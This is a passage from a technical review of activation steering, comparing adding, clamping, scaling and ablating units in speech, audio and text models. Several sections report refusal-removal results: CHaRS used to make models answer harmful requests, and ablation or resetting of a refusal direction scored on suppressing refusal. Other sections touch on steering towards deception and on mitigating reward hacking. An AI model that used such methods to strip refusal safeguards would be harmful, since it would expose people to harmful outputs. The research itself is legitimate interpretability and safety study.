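| Qwen3-TTS | 1.4% | 2.4% | 2.7% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| MOSS-TTS | 7.0% | 5.3% | 5.0% | 7.5% | 7.9% |
| CosyVoice2 | 2.4% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 4.2% | 17.6% |

At these milder settings, adding and clamping did about equally well in five of the six comparisons. In the sixth, clamping garbled CosyVoice2's speech, producing four times as many errors as adding. CosyVoice2 spoke slightly faster under clamping (1.29 times its normal rate, against 1.21 under adding), but that difference seems too small to explain the extra errors. Both operations changed the voice only modestly. The largest change came when Qwen3-TTS was made to speak faster, which lowered voice similarity from 0.581 to 0.514 with adding and 0.471 with clamping.

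Clamping still extended the range of possible speaking rates. In the calibration test on Qwen3-TTS, adding could not slow speech below 0.85 times the normal rate, although the same setting reached 0.77 on the larger test set. Clamping reached 0.60 in the stress test, with a word error rate only two points higher than that of unedited speech.

Speaking rate may be unusually well suited to clamping. All speech has a rate, so a target rate makes sense at every token, whereas a concept like the Eiffel Tower is irrelevant to most tokens.

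### Does the same build-up occur in text?

Edits to a steered text model can affect later tokens in two ways. The words already written may contain more of the concept, which changes the readings at the next token. The model also stores results from earlier tokens for attention to use, and in the layers above the edit those results include the edit's effects. A clamp at one layer responds to the changed words, because they affect the reading at that layer. It cannot measure the stored results in higher layers, because its input comes only from the layers below.

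Editing less often may avoid the problem. *VERS* (2026) cites earlier work in which editing every token made text incoherent after a few turns of conversation. Its own method adds a vector only at paragraph breaks, about 36 times per answer, to stop a reasoning model from expressing doubt. This removed 99 to 100% of detected doubt at every position up to the fiftieth paragraph, and repetition fell as the answer went on. So adding doesn't always do more damage as a text grows.

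Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, provide related evidence from vectors trained to bring concepts into a model's answers. One kind edits every token, and another edits only four prompt tokens. On a small set of school mathematics problems, Gemma 2 9B answered 93.0% correctly without steering, 8.6% with edits at every token and 68.4% with edits to four. For Qwen2.5 32B, the figures were 97.0%, 6.6% and 78.2%.

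In Qwen, the prompt-only vectors also steered better on those problems, scoring 1.04 against 0.75, so they were not simply weaker. In Gemma, they steered worse. These results show that adding at every token can do a lot of damage, but they don't show that the damage grows as an answer gets longer. The vectors were also trained for different positions, so the number of edits is not the only difference between them.

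*A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) instead reduces the steering strength with each token. This limits the total push without measuring anything, but it also weakens steering late in an answer, whether or not the concept is still present.

Recent methods for text also use one-sided clamps. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) offers a choice between adding, setting a ceiling and setting a floor at every reasoning token. It uses a floor only to introduce content that would otherwise be missing. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) includes a method that moves a token to a target only if its reading is on the unwanted side of a boundary. One-sided clamps should also prevent the build-up in the 80% example.

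### Vectors trained for each operation

Bao and colleagues also compared adding and clamping mathematically, for vectors that gradient descent trains together with their strength. Let v be the vector, α its strength and u the unit vector along v. The edits change an activation h by

- adding: z = αv
- clamping: z = αv − (u · h)u

They examine how each coordinate of z behaves as a model gets wider. Training is stable if the typical coordinate neither grows without limit nor shrinks to zero. It is efficient if both α and v keep contributing to the learned edit.

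Adding and clamping need the same settings. The learning rates of α and v must be inversely related, and neither starting value may be too large relative to its learning rate.

Adding and clamping differ when the settings are poor. If α and v are too small, αv shrinks towards zero in a wide model and adding does almost nothing. Clamping still subtracts (u · h)u, so its edit cannot vanish after the first training step. But when αv is close to zero, this subtraction leaves only directional ablation, which removes a concept when the aim was to introduce one. Clamping also does not stop αv from becoming too large, which would destabilise either operation.

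In practice, Bao and colleagues found "no essential difference" between adding and clamping. They recommend adding because it is simpler and takes less computation. The saving hardly matters, since by their estimate either edit takes less than 0.001% of the model's own computation. They tested only ten concepts per model, but the result is still informative because training could fit the vector and its strength to each operation, and the clamp did not depend on a separate encoder.

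### Why the results disagree

Model size explains little of the difference in results. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B are about the same size but gave opposite results, and clamping did best in the stress test on speech systems with only 0.5 and 0.6 billion parameters.

Encoder errors may better explain why clamping scored lower than adding. Wu and colleagues steered the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B with autoencoders made for the base model. This mismatch should hurt clamping more than adding, which does not use the encoder. In the 9B model, whose autoencoders matched, the average for clamping was 0.123, up from 0.062 in the 2B model, while the average for adding barely changed, from 0.164 to 0.166. The model's size also changed, so this is only suggestive. Ordinary reading errors matter little when the target is several times the maximum, so they could hardly halve a score by themselves. A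 missing cut-off could matter more, because it would affect almost every token.

Feature quality affects the size of the scores more than the choice of operation does. Wu and colleagues scored 0.191 by adding at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. For the same layer, Bao and colleagues list a score of 0.546, which Arad and colleagues reached by picking features for their effect on the output rather than for the text that activates them. Both operations write the same decoder vector, so poor features don't directly favour adding, but they bring scores so close to zero that a few successes can decide the ranking. The Eiffel Tower is also an easier target than some of the benchmark's labels, such as "Statements about the nature and condition of entities".

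Across the benchmark's 500 concepts, clamping had a win rate of 41.6% against adding, with ties counted as half a win. The share of concepts on which adding won was therefore only about 17 percentage points higher than the share on which clamping won. A test of a single concept could easily have favoured clamping, even though adding did better overall.

Answer length may also have contributed, since the Gemma answers stopped at 128 tokens and the Llama answers at 512. If pushes build up in text as they do in speech, clamping's advantage would look smaller in short answers. Nobody has tested this by running both operations on the same concepts at several lengths.

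The choice of strength has the most direct evidence behind it. Wu and colleagues chose a strength for each operation and concept from only five instructions, which leaves much to chance. When Bao and colleagues repeated that procedure for a trained vector with different random splits of the instructions, the vector's average score ranged from 0.831 to 0.906. That range is about as wide as the gap between adding and clamping, although it would probably be narrower for those two methods because their scores are so low. The Eiffel Tower experiment used one strength for both operations. Only the speech study compared them both at the same setting and at about the same effect. Matching the effect removed most of clamping's advantage in word errors and made adding the better choice for speeding up CosyVoice2.

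## Experiments that compare deactivating units with turning them up

Adding and high clamps strengthen a concept in a model, while deactivation takes something away. Experiments that both deactivate a unit and turn it up therefore test two different things about it, as well as ranking the two methods.

### Needed or enough

If a behaviour disappears when an experimenter switches a unit off, the behaviour needed that unit, at least on the texts tested. If turning the unit up makes the behaviour appear, the unit was enough to produce it in a model that otherwise ran as usual.

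Showing that a unit is enough to cause a behavior does not show that the behavior needs it, or the reverse. Suppose a model refuses a request whenever the contributions of two neurons add up to more than 5. If each contributes 6, either neuron is enough to cause the refusal, so switching one off changes nothing. If each contributes 3, the refusal requires both, so switching off either one stops it.

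Deactivating a unit understates its role if other components compensate, and overstates it if zero is an abnormal value for that unit. Turning a unit up can change behaviour just by disturbing the model, as in the Qwen experiment where a steering vector for a different task worked better than the one for the intended task. A convincing experiment therefore also edits random units and measures behaviours that should not change.

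### One scale from off to double

Multiplying a unit's activation by a factor s puts both tests on one scale. For a neuron with activation a and output vector w, the edit is

h′ = h + (s − 1)aw

Multiplying a neuron's activation by a factor s turns the neuron off at s = 0, leaves it unchanged at s = 1 and doubles its activation at s = 2. The changes at 0 and 2 are equal in size and opposite in direction. The table shows a neuron's new activation for three factors and, for comparison, after adding 3.

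| Activation before | × 0 | × 2 | × −1 | Adding 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 0 | 6 | −3 | 6 |
| −2 | 0 | −4 | 2 | 1 |

Doubling a unit's activation has no effect if the activation is zero. Doubling is therefore a weak test of whether the unit is enough to produce a behaviour, since it only shows whether strengthening an existing signal strengthens the behaviour. An experimenter who wants to know whether turning on an inactive unit produces the behaviour has to add to its activation or clamp it to a nonzero value.

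Deactivating a unit can only lower its activation to zero, but an intervention can also set it to a negative value. Farrell and colleagues reported in 2024 that setting sparse autoencoder features to zero was ineffective at removing biology knowledge from small Gemma models, and that removing it required negative values.

### Emotion neurons in three audio models

Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026), in *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, deactivated and turned up the same neurons. They tested three models that take speech as input and produce text. Each model received a clip and chose the speaker's emotion from five numbered options, whose order changed from clip to clip. The clips came from three public collections, with 200 or 500 test clips per emotion.

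To find the neurons for each emotion, they took other clips that the model had labelled correctly and measured how often each neuron's gate was positive in clips of each emotion. They tried several ways of ranking neurons by these shares. One of the two that worked well scores a neuron by the gap between its highest and second-highest shares. They kept the top 0.5% of neurons for each emotion and multiplied their gates by 0 or by 1 + α, which multiplies the whole activation by the same factor.

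The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over the three collections.

| Model | Off: same emotion | Off: other emotions | Up: same emotion | Up: other emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | −13.5 | +1.8 | +2.7 | −0.6 |
| Kimi-Audio | −11.7 | +0.4 | +1.9 | −0.4 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | −14.6 | +0.7 | +3.4 | −0.7 |

Editing equally many random neurons changed accuracy by about half a point at most. The models evidently needed the selected neurons to recognise the matching emotion. There is weaker evidence that these neurons are enough for recognition, since turning them up raised accuracy by only 2 to 3 points. The small gain is more likely due to weak activations than to a lack of room for improvement, since the models were right only about half the time to begin with. When a model misses anger in a voice, its anger neurons are probably only weakly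 active, so multiplying their activations adds little.

Even those gains came mostly from the models guessing the turned-up emotion more often. A model with its anger neurons turned up answers "anger" more often, which is right for a few more angry clips and wrong for a few more of the others. In Qwen2.5-Omni, turning up one emotion's neurons raised accuracy on that emotion by 2.73 points and lowered it on the other four by an average of 0.60. The five emotions were equally common in the test, so overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, as it did in the other two models. Deactivating an emotion's neurons lowered overall accuracy by only 1.3 to 2.4 points, because the models did slightly better on the remaining emotions.

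Zhao and colleagues got a very different result when they chose the neurons whose gates were most often positive for an emotion, whether or not they were just as active for the others. Deactivating these neurons in Audio Flamingo 3 lowered accuracy by 34.6 points on the matching emotion and 35.3 on the others, while turning them up changed accuracy by 0.2 points or less. A unit can therefore be necessary for a task without being useful for steering it. Neurons that are active on nearly all speech may supply something constant that later layers rely on. Removing them would then disrupt every answer, while turning them up would not favour any particular emotion.

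### Turning up every emotion at once

In ordinary use, nobody specifies which emotion the model should detect, so Zhao and colleagues also doubled the activations of the neurons for all five emotions together. The table shows accuracy before and after.

| Collection | Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | Kimi-Audio | Audio Flamingo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP | 48.4 → 49.0 | 64.6 → 60.7 | 59.5 → 61.6 |
| MELD | 45.3 → 44.5 | 57.4 → 53.2 | 49.4 → 48.3 |
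| MSP-Podcast | 44.9 → 45.9 | 47.9 → 46.4 | 51.9 → 54.0 |

Kimi-Audio got worse on every collection, and all three models got worse on MELD. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the emotions interfere with one another, so that pushing all of them makes the model less decisive.

Two of their other results make this less certain. In one variant, the model first answered without any edit, and the experimenters then doubled the activity of only the neurons for the emotion it had chosen. Kimi-Audio's score on IEMOCAP fell by 4.0 points, even though only one emotion was amplified at a time. In another variant, they divided the extra strength among the emotions according to how active each one's neurons already were. Kimi-Audio's scores on the three collections then changed little, by +0.5, −0.6 and −0.2 points. But dividing the strength five ways gives an average factor of only about 1.2, and multiplying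 every emotion's neurons by 1.3 was just as harmless. The smaller factor therefore explains the result just as well as reduced interference does. Amplifying pairs of emotions would be a more direct test, which Zhao and colleagues leave to future work.

Each answer in these experiments was a single option number. Doubling neurons might also damage longer text, but this format would not reveal it.

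### Factors far above 2

Larger multipliers are common in work that aims to improve a model's answers. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, present a method called AUSteer, which scales at most 100 selected units. Each unit is one coordinate of an attention head's or an MLP block's activation vector, not a neuron in the sense used so far. To choose the units, they compare pairs of good and bad answers and look for coordinates that are higher, or lower, on the good answer in most pairs. The new value of a selected coordinate x is

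x′ = (1 + γ)x

where γ is αr if the coordinate is usually higher on good answers and −αr if it is usually lower. Here r is the share of pairs that fit the pattern, which is normally between 0.5 and 1, and α is the overall strength.

The best values of α ranged from 8 to 100. With α = 8 and r = 0.75, the formula multiplies coordinates of the first kind by 7 and those of the second kind by −5. The edit preserves the sign of coordinates of the second kind only while αr is below 1, although Feng and colleagues describe it as preserving the sign of each activation. At the strengths they used, a unit that was meant to go down ends up far on the other side of zero. Scaling can also move a unit the wrong way. For example, multiplying by 7 turns −2 into −14, even if the coordinate is supposed to be higher.

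AUSteer nevertheless raised average accuracy on five tests of common sense and mathematics from 56.0% to 61.3% in Llama 2 7B and from 78.2% to 84.0% in Gemma 2 9B. When Feng and colleagues replaced the scaling in Gemma with a fixed addition to each selected unit, the average was 1.9 points lower. This suggests that an edit works better when it depends on the current activation, as scaling and clamping both do. However, they compared only accuracy, and a difference in the size of the edits could explain part of the gap.

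The number of scaled units mattered more. On COPA, a test of cause and effect, Llama 2 scored 70.8% without steering and 82.8% with fewer than 100 scaled units. The score fell to 77.2% with 200 units, 73.2% with 500 and 70.8% with 1,000. Deactivation shows a similar trade-off. When Zhao and colleagues switched off a larger share of neurons, they impaired the matching emotion more, but they also impaired the other emotions more.

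Feng and colleagues also conclude that turning useful units up works better than turning unhelpful ones down. On COPA, turning units down raised accuracy by 0.8 points, compared with 12.0 for AUSteer. On WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, the gains were almost equal, at 2.2 and 2.4 points. But they turned down the units that least distinguished good answers from bad ones, multiplying them by factors between 0.05 and 0.99, while AUSteer multiplied the most informative units by much larger factors. The experiment therefore doesn't show how turning the same units up or down by the same amount would compare.

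Some of the improvement may again come from a change in how the model guesses. Scaling a single coordinate of one attention head raised Llama 2's accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions from 70.5% to 74.5%. In the example that Feng and colleagues examine, this coordinate makes "yes" more likely and "no" less likely. This shift would raise the score of any model that answers "no" too often, even without a better understanding of the questions.

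### Stopping short of zero

An experimenter can also try to weaken a concept by multiplying activations by a factor between 0 and 1, or by applying the edit only at some tokens. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) tried both in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, using a method they call NeuronLens. Their "neurons" are coordinates of the residual stream near the end of the model. For each concept, they selected the coordinates with the largest average absolute value on examples of that concept (30% of all coordinates in Llama 3.2 3B).

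On examples of one concept, a coordinate's values roughly follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. NeuronLens edits the coordinate only when its value lies within

μ − 2.5σ to μ + 2.5σ

This works like the token-by-token gates described earlier for adding. The range covers nearly all the values the coordinate takes when the concept is present, and values outside the range stay unchanged.

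In one test, Llama sorted short encyclopedia texts into 14 categories. The table gives averages of the per-category results. Before the edits, accuracy was 100% and perplexity on Wikipedia text was 7.0.

| Edit to the selected coordinates | Target category (points) | Other categories (points) | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| × 0, always | −98 | −90 | 5.2 |
| × 0, within the range | −98 | −67 | 0.9 |
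| × 0.125, always | −71 | −32 | 3.2 |
| × 0.125, within the range | −70 | −23 | 0.7 |
| Set to μ, always | −94 | −63 | 7.9 |
| Set to μ, within the range | −94 | −41 | 0.5 |

Keeping an eighth of each activation, rather than setting it to zero, reduced the target effect by 27 points and the side effect on the other categories by 58 points. Most of the side effect therefore came from the last step, from an eighth to zero. An experimenter who tests only s = 0 would conclude that the coordinates can't be used selectively.

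The range limit nearly eliminated the rise in perplexity without weakening the target effect. It protected the other categories much less, and with zeroing they still lost 67 points. The range seems to separate the sorting task from ordinary text better than it separates one category from another. That would make sense if the same large coordinates are active for every category, and Haider and colleagues found considerable overlap in GPT-2 between the coordinates they selected for different concepts.

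Replacing activations with an average (mean ablation) raised perplexity more than zeroing them did, whereas mean ablation was the safer choice in the experiments on massive activations. The results probably differ because the averages were taken over different texts. Here μ is the average over examples of the target concept, so using it everywhere inserts a typical value for that concept into texts about something else, which is what this report earlier called spoofing.

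### Removing single coordinates or a whole direction

Haider and colleagues also compared their method with directional ablation and with adding a difference-in-means vector. The same Llama model sorted news stories into four categories. The table shows the lowest and highest result for each edit.

| Edit | Target category (points) | Other categories (points) | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
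| Directional ablation | −100 | −92 to −100 | 902 to 1,068 |
| Coordinates × 0, within the range | −89 to −98 | −19 to −39 | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Adding a steering vector | −3 to −100 | −1 to −35 | 0.9 to 1.4 |

Directional ablation destroyed the model's ability to predict text and lowered its MMLU score by about 21 points from a baseline of 53%. Adding left the text almost intact and removed three of the four categories, but had little effect on the fourth.

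Directional ablation is rarely this harmful. The ablated direction may have had an average reading far from zero, as in the recurrent network that produced strings of digits. Resetting the reading along this direction to its average on ordinary text would test this explanation. Without that test, the result is better evidence about this direction than about directional ablation in general. In a May 2026 comparison, Herring and colleagues found the opposite pattern: deactivation preserved text quality and strong addition reduced it. However, the strength scales for the two methods were not equivalent.

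Adding a vector taken from the last token of each example, instead of the average over its tokens, removed all four categories more reliably but raised perplexity by 2.2 to 5.7. Adding it only to coordinates within the concept's range reduced the rise to between 0.9 and 1.8.

Deactivating sparse features could also have large side effects. Deactivating 81 features of an autoencoder with about 16,000 raised perplexity by 9.5, compared with 1.0 when the edit applied only within each feature's range. With 59 features of a larger autoencoder, the increases were 6.2 and 0.3. The experimenters chose features that were consistently active on examples of a concept. If these features are also active on much other text, deactivating them would affect that text too.

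### One language up, the others off

Turning up and deactivating units can also work together. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) tests whether steering can make a model answer in a chosen language when the question is in another. It has 70 open-ended questions in each of 32 languages. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of answers in the chosen language and the answers' relevance to the question. A language model judges relevance regardless of the answer's language.

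The experimenters ran each model on 10 million tokens per language and selected neurons that were active mainly in one or a few languages. They then turned up a chosen language's neurons, either by adding each neuron's average activation in that language or by clamping the neuron at that average. Unlike multiplication, both edits can switch on inactive neurons, which matters because a model reading a Spanish question has little German activity to multiply.

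In Llama 3.1 8B, turning up the chosen language's neurons worked better when the neurons of other languages were also deactivated. A plausible reason is that the question keeps the neurons of its own language active, and these compete with the chosen language's neurons to influence the answer. If so, when turning up alone fails, it does so partly because it leaves those competing neurons active.

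The next table compares the neuron method with adding a difference-in-means vector to the residual stream and with instructing the model in English to answer in the chosen language.

| Model and method | In the chosen language | Relevance | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, neurons | 80.2 | 80.0 | 80.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, adding | 83.5 | 85.5 | 84.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction | 54.8 | 88.5 | 67.7 |
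| Aya Expanse 8B, neurons | 91.3 | 82.1 | 84.2 |
| Aya Expanse 8B, adding | 80.7 | 92.1 | 83.1 |
| Aya Expanse 8B, instruction | 94.7 | 87.5 | 90.2 |

In Llama, the neuron method fell furthest behind adding for two closely related languages, Danish and Norwegian. The model answered in Danish 38.2% of the time with the neuron method and 92.8% with adding, and for Norwegian the figures were 56.9% and 90.3%. Related languages share many of the selected neurons, so activating the Danish ones may also make the model more likely to answer in Norwegian or Swedish.

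In Aya, the neuron method seems to lower relevance by 10 points compared with adding, but much of that gap comes from how the benchmark measures relevance. An answer can get full marks for relevance even if steering fails and the model answers in the language of the question. When the chosen language was Swahili, the neuron method produced it 99.5% of the time, with a relevance score of 14.2. Adding scored 77.5 for relevance but produced Swahili only 34.1% of the time. Aya's Swahili is weak in any case, since a plain instruction produced it 98.8% of the time with a relevance score of 48.0. The neuron method still reduced relevance considerably more than the instruction did. In German, which Aya handles well, both methods succeeded at least 97% of the time, with almost identical relevance scores of 95.1 for neurons and 94.8 for adding.

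## How evenly each operation works across concepts and prompts

An operation can work well on average but fail for particular prompts or concepts, as turning up language neurons did for Danish. This unevenness comes partly from the arithmetic of the operations and partly from directions that represent the concept poorly.

### Where the variation goes

Across a set of prompts, readings along a unit direction have mean μ and standard deviation σ. Under the general formula given earlier, an edit adds c − λr to a reading r, making it c + (1 − λ)r.

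| Operation | Mean push | Spread of pushes | Mean new reading | Spread of new readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding α | α | 0 | μ + α | σ |
| Clamping at c | c − μ | σ | c | 0 |
| Deactivation | −μ | σ | 0 | 0 |

For any λ from 0 to 1, the pushes have a spread of λσ and the new readings have a spread of (1 − λ)σ. These add up to σ, so such an edit can't remove the variation between prompts. Adding leaves the variation in the readings, while clamping and deactivation move it into the pushes.

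Suppose three prompts have readings of 2, 5 and 8. Adding 4 raises them to 6, 9 and 12. Clamping at 9 produces the same average reading, but raises the three readings by 7, 4 and 1. Deactivation sets all three to 0, which changes them by −2, −5 and −8.

If a behaviour rises steadily with the reading, adding should change it by the same amount on every prompt, so the differences between prompts should remain. Clamping should make the prompts behave alike, but it would weaken the concept on prompts where the reading was already above the target. Deactivation should have the most effect on prompts where the concept was strongest and, for a sparse feature, should leave most other prompts unchanged.

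The same setting also affects different concepts unevenly. Adding 4 shifts a concept with σ = 1 by four standard deviations, but one with σ = 8 by only half a standard deviation. Clamping at 9 hardly moves a concept whose mean is already 8. Deactivation has no strength to choose, and its push matches the size of the concept's own readings.

The affine-editing experiments on refusal largely supported the prediction for clamping, because the setting mattered more than the prompt. The prediction for adding has been much less accurate in tests. The studies discussed here did not measure whether deactivation affects each prompt in proportion to its reading.

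### Steering that works backwards

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested adding on 40 sets of two-choice questions, most of them about a model's personality and opinions. They used Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. For each question they measured how far the model preferred the answer that shows the target behaviour:

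m = score of that answer − score of the other answer

They repeated this at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5 times the steering vector, and fitted a straight line whose slope is the question's steerability. They added the vector only at the last token, so at a given strength the reading rose by the same amount on every question.

The slopes nevertheless varied widely within every set, and some were negative, meaning that steering towards the behaviour made the model less likely to choose it. In several sets, nearly half the questions had negative slopes. A later paper, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), compared vectors made from different kinds of prompt. Steering had the opposite of its intended effect on 29 to 43% of all test questions, depending on the kind of prompt, and on about half in the six sets that were hardest to steer.

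The labels on the answers explain part of this variation. Tan and colleagues randomised whether the target answer was A or B, and whether it was Yes or No. Models were still easier to steer when the target answer had one label rather than the other, and the label that made steering easier differed between sets. If a vector raises the target answer's lead by 1 but also raises B's lead over A by 2, the target answer's lead grows by 3 on questions where it is B and shrinks by 1 where it is A. The average gain is 1, so the vector appears to work even though it lowers the target answer's lead on half the questions.

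The pushes were equal, so the problem comes from the vector or from how later layers respond to it. Clamping along the same vector would therefore probably not fix it, because raising the reading would still favour B. A two-sided clamp would also cause new backward movements by lowering readings that are above the target. Tan and colleagues did not test clamping on these questions, so this is a prediction.

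Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for warning signs in the examples used to make the vector. He used 36 of these question sets with the same Llama model. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions, and when the readings of the two groups overlapped little. A standard measure of the overlap is

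d′ = (μ⁺ − μ⁻) / s

where μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the groups' mean readings and s is the typical spread within a group. When d′ is small, many examples without the behaviour have higher readings than examples with it, so a higher reading doesn't reliably mean more of the behaviour.

Braun also made vectors from seven kinds of prompt, which pointed in different directions but worked about equally well and tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. Tan and colleagues likewise found that steerability depended more on the question set than on the model. Better wording of the training prompts therefore seems unlikely to fix the behaviours that steer worst. Braun concludes that a single direction approximates some behaviours badly, though Tan and colleagues note that small or poor-quality question sets could also be the cause.

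A whole vector can also have the opposite of its intended effect. Siu and colleagues tried contrastive activation addition at strengths from −3 to 3, using vectors that pointed from wrong answers towards right ones. In four of five models, a negative strength worked best for preventing answers that contradict a supplied text. They chose these settings using only 94 prompts, so some of the choices may be due to chance.

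### Differences between kinds of behaviour

Multiple-choice questions are a narrow test. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) instead tested free-form answers from Llama 3.1 8B, adding vectors for 50 behaviours at layer 15. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it showed the target behaviour. The table compares steering with prompting the same model to adopt the behaviour.

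| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Results for a fifth kind, style and formatting, varied too much to summarise. Steering worked for double spacing but often failed for capital letters. Bas and Novak suggest that adding can strengthen a disposition the model already has but can't supply the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person.

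That explanation fits the public figures better than the other categories. When Bas and Novak varied the strength, character types and style had the highest peak scores and personality traits had lower ones, which is nearly the reverse of the order in the table. Public figures did worst in both analyses. Coherence averaged only 49.3 under steering, compared with about 88 with instructions, so a high trait score did not guarantee a usable answer.

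The operation may contribute to these differences. Scores rose and then fell as steering strength increased, and they peaked at different strengths for different kinds of behaviour. The paper doesn't describe rescaling the vectors to a common length, so the same multiplier probably steered some behaviours more strongly than others. Bas and Novak also used one layer throughout, which may work better for personality than for biography.

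Across the 50 behaviours, steering success had almost no correlation (−0.045) with the distance between the positive and negative examples. This seems to contradict Braun, but the distance here was not divided by the spread of the examples. Both results may be right, because two groups can be far apart on average and still overlap heavily.

### Concepts that one direction does not cover

Averaging can produce a bad direction even from good examples. Suppose a concept takes two forms, equally common in the examples. One form needs a push of +4 along some direction and the other needs a push of −2. The difference in means pushes both by +1, which is too weak for the first form and in the wrong direction for the second.

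Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, treat steering as a problem of moving one cloud of activations onto another with as little movement as possible. If both clouds are bell-shaped, the solution along a single direction is

r′ = μ₂ + (σ₂ / σ₁)(r − μ₁)

where μ₁ and σ₁ describe the starting readings and μ₂ and σ₂ the wanted ones. When the spreads are equal, this reduces to r′ = r + (μ₂ − μ₁), which is adding. When the wanted readings have no spread, it reduces to r′ = μ₂, which is clamping. So adding assumes that the wanted behaviour varies as much as the unwanted one, and clamping assumes that it doesn't vary at all.

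Their method, CHaRS, drops the assumption of a single cloud. It works in three steps:

1. Sort the activations for each of the two behaviours into clusters.
2. Match the starting clusters to the wanted ones, allowing a cluster to have several partial matches.
3. Push each new activation by a weighted average of the differences between matched clusters, giving most weight to the starting clusters nearest to it.

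Within each matched pair this is still adding, but the direction now depends on the input.

Abdullaev and colleagues tested CHaRS on getting seven models to answer harmful requests that they would normally refuse. It succeeded more often than steering with a single direction in every model, by 1 to 7 percentage points, which is only one to seven more successes out of 104 test requests. They also tuned the number of clusters for each model, and success did not rise steadily with that number, so choosing the best-scoring number may account for part of the gain.

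Without steering, 4.8% of Llama 3 8B's continuations were toxic. Linear-AcT, an earlier method that adjusts both mean and spread but uses no clusters, reduced this to 1.9%, and CHaRS reduced it to 1.2%. CHaRS also raised perplexity further, to 9.85 compared with 9.32, so it may have done better partly by making larger changes. Giving each cluster its own spread brought no further improvement, perhaps because there were too few examples to estimate each spread.

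### Features that depend on layer, strength and context

Steering with sparse features can also be uneven, even though each feature is supposed to stand for one concept. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) repeated the main demonstrations from Claude 3 Sonnet on Llama 3.1 8B, using published autoencoders for all 32 layers. They could steer the model towards coffee, regret or making lists, but steering tended to produce chaotic text in early layers and had little effect in late ones.

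Changing the steering strength had erratic effects. With a feature for coffee and health at strength 5, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee. At 6 it named hot tea first, and at 8 it began to make grammatical errors. A tennis feature changed the model's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer at strength 1, and to tennis only at 2. Other features needed strengths of 10 or 15.

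Ronge and colleagues present these as examples and did not measure how common they are. They sampled the words with a fixed random seed, so a small amount of steering could switch the output from baseball to soccer for reasons unrelated to what the tennis feature represents. Sampling several continuations at each strength would have shown whether the switch was a consistent effect.

Other failures clearly came from the features. One feature labelled "references to coffee" responded to the letters "coff", so any of the three operations would have affected the wrong thing. Steering it strongly downwards stopped the model from writing "coffin" in a sentence about a funeral, and it used words such as "casket" instead.

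Ronge and colleagues also found a feature labelled as climate change that was active on 96.7% of tokens. Deactivating it would act on nearly every token, so the prediction that deactivation acts only where the concept is present holds only if the feature is sparse and correctly labelled.

It is unclear which operation these experiments used. The main text describes multiplying the feature's reading by 1 + k, which would also multiply the spread of its readings by 1 + k and make them more uneven within a text. The list of settings instead describes multiplying the feature's vector by the strength, which is the adding operation. The results show that feature steering can be fragile, but they don't establish which operation was responsible.

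### Safety behaviours under adding, ablation and resetting

Siu and colleagues compared three operations on the same models, using five methods. Two of the methods find a direction by difference in means. One then removes that direction from the activations (ablation), and the other resets the component along it to its average on examples without the behaviour. The remaining three methods add a direction, and each finds it differently. One takes a difference in means from two-choice questions, another uses the direction in which the activations vary most, and LAT uses the direction in which differences between random pairs vary most. LAT also adds at several layers.

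They steered to suppress refusal, reduce hallucination and reduce bias, and measured the effect on all the other safety behaviours in the benchmark. Effectiveness is the share of the gap to a perfect score that steering closed. Entanglement is the root-mean-square change in the other behaviours. The table gives effectiveness divided by entanglement for Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Higher is better, and a negative value means the target behaviour got worse.

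| Target and model | Ablation | Reset | Adding, difference in means | Adding, greatest variation | Adding, LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressing refusal, Gemma | none | 5.96 | 0.00 | −0.25 | −0.73 |
| Suppressing refusal, Llama | 6.70 | 7.91 | 0.90 | 0.54 | −0.29 |
| Suppressing refusal, Qwen | 4.62 | 9.68 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Reducing hallucination, Gemma | −0.66 | −0.96 | 0.04 | −0.79 | −0.31 |
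| Reducing hallucination, Llama | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 1.76 | 0.20 |
| Reducing hallucination, Qwen | 0.49 | 1.20 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Reducing bias, Gemma | 5.22 | 2.00 | −0.41 | 1.77 | 7.05 |
| Reducing bias, Llama | 5.61 | 4.19 | 4.26 | 2.13 | 1.42 |
| Reducing bias, Qwen | 6.88 | 2.15 | −0.05 | 5.31 | 8.37 |

One entry, for ablating refusal in Gemma, is missing because Siu and colleagues rejected every setting for changing the model's response to ordinary instructions too much.

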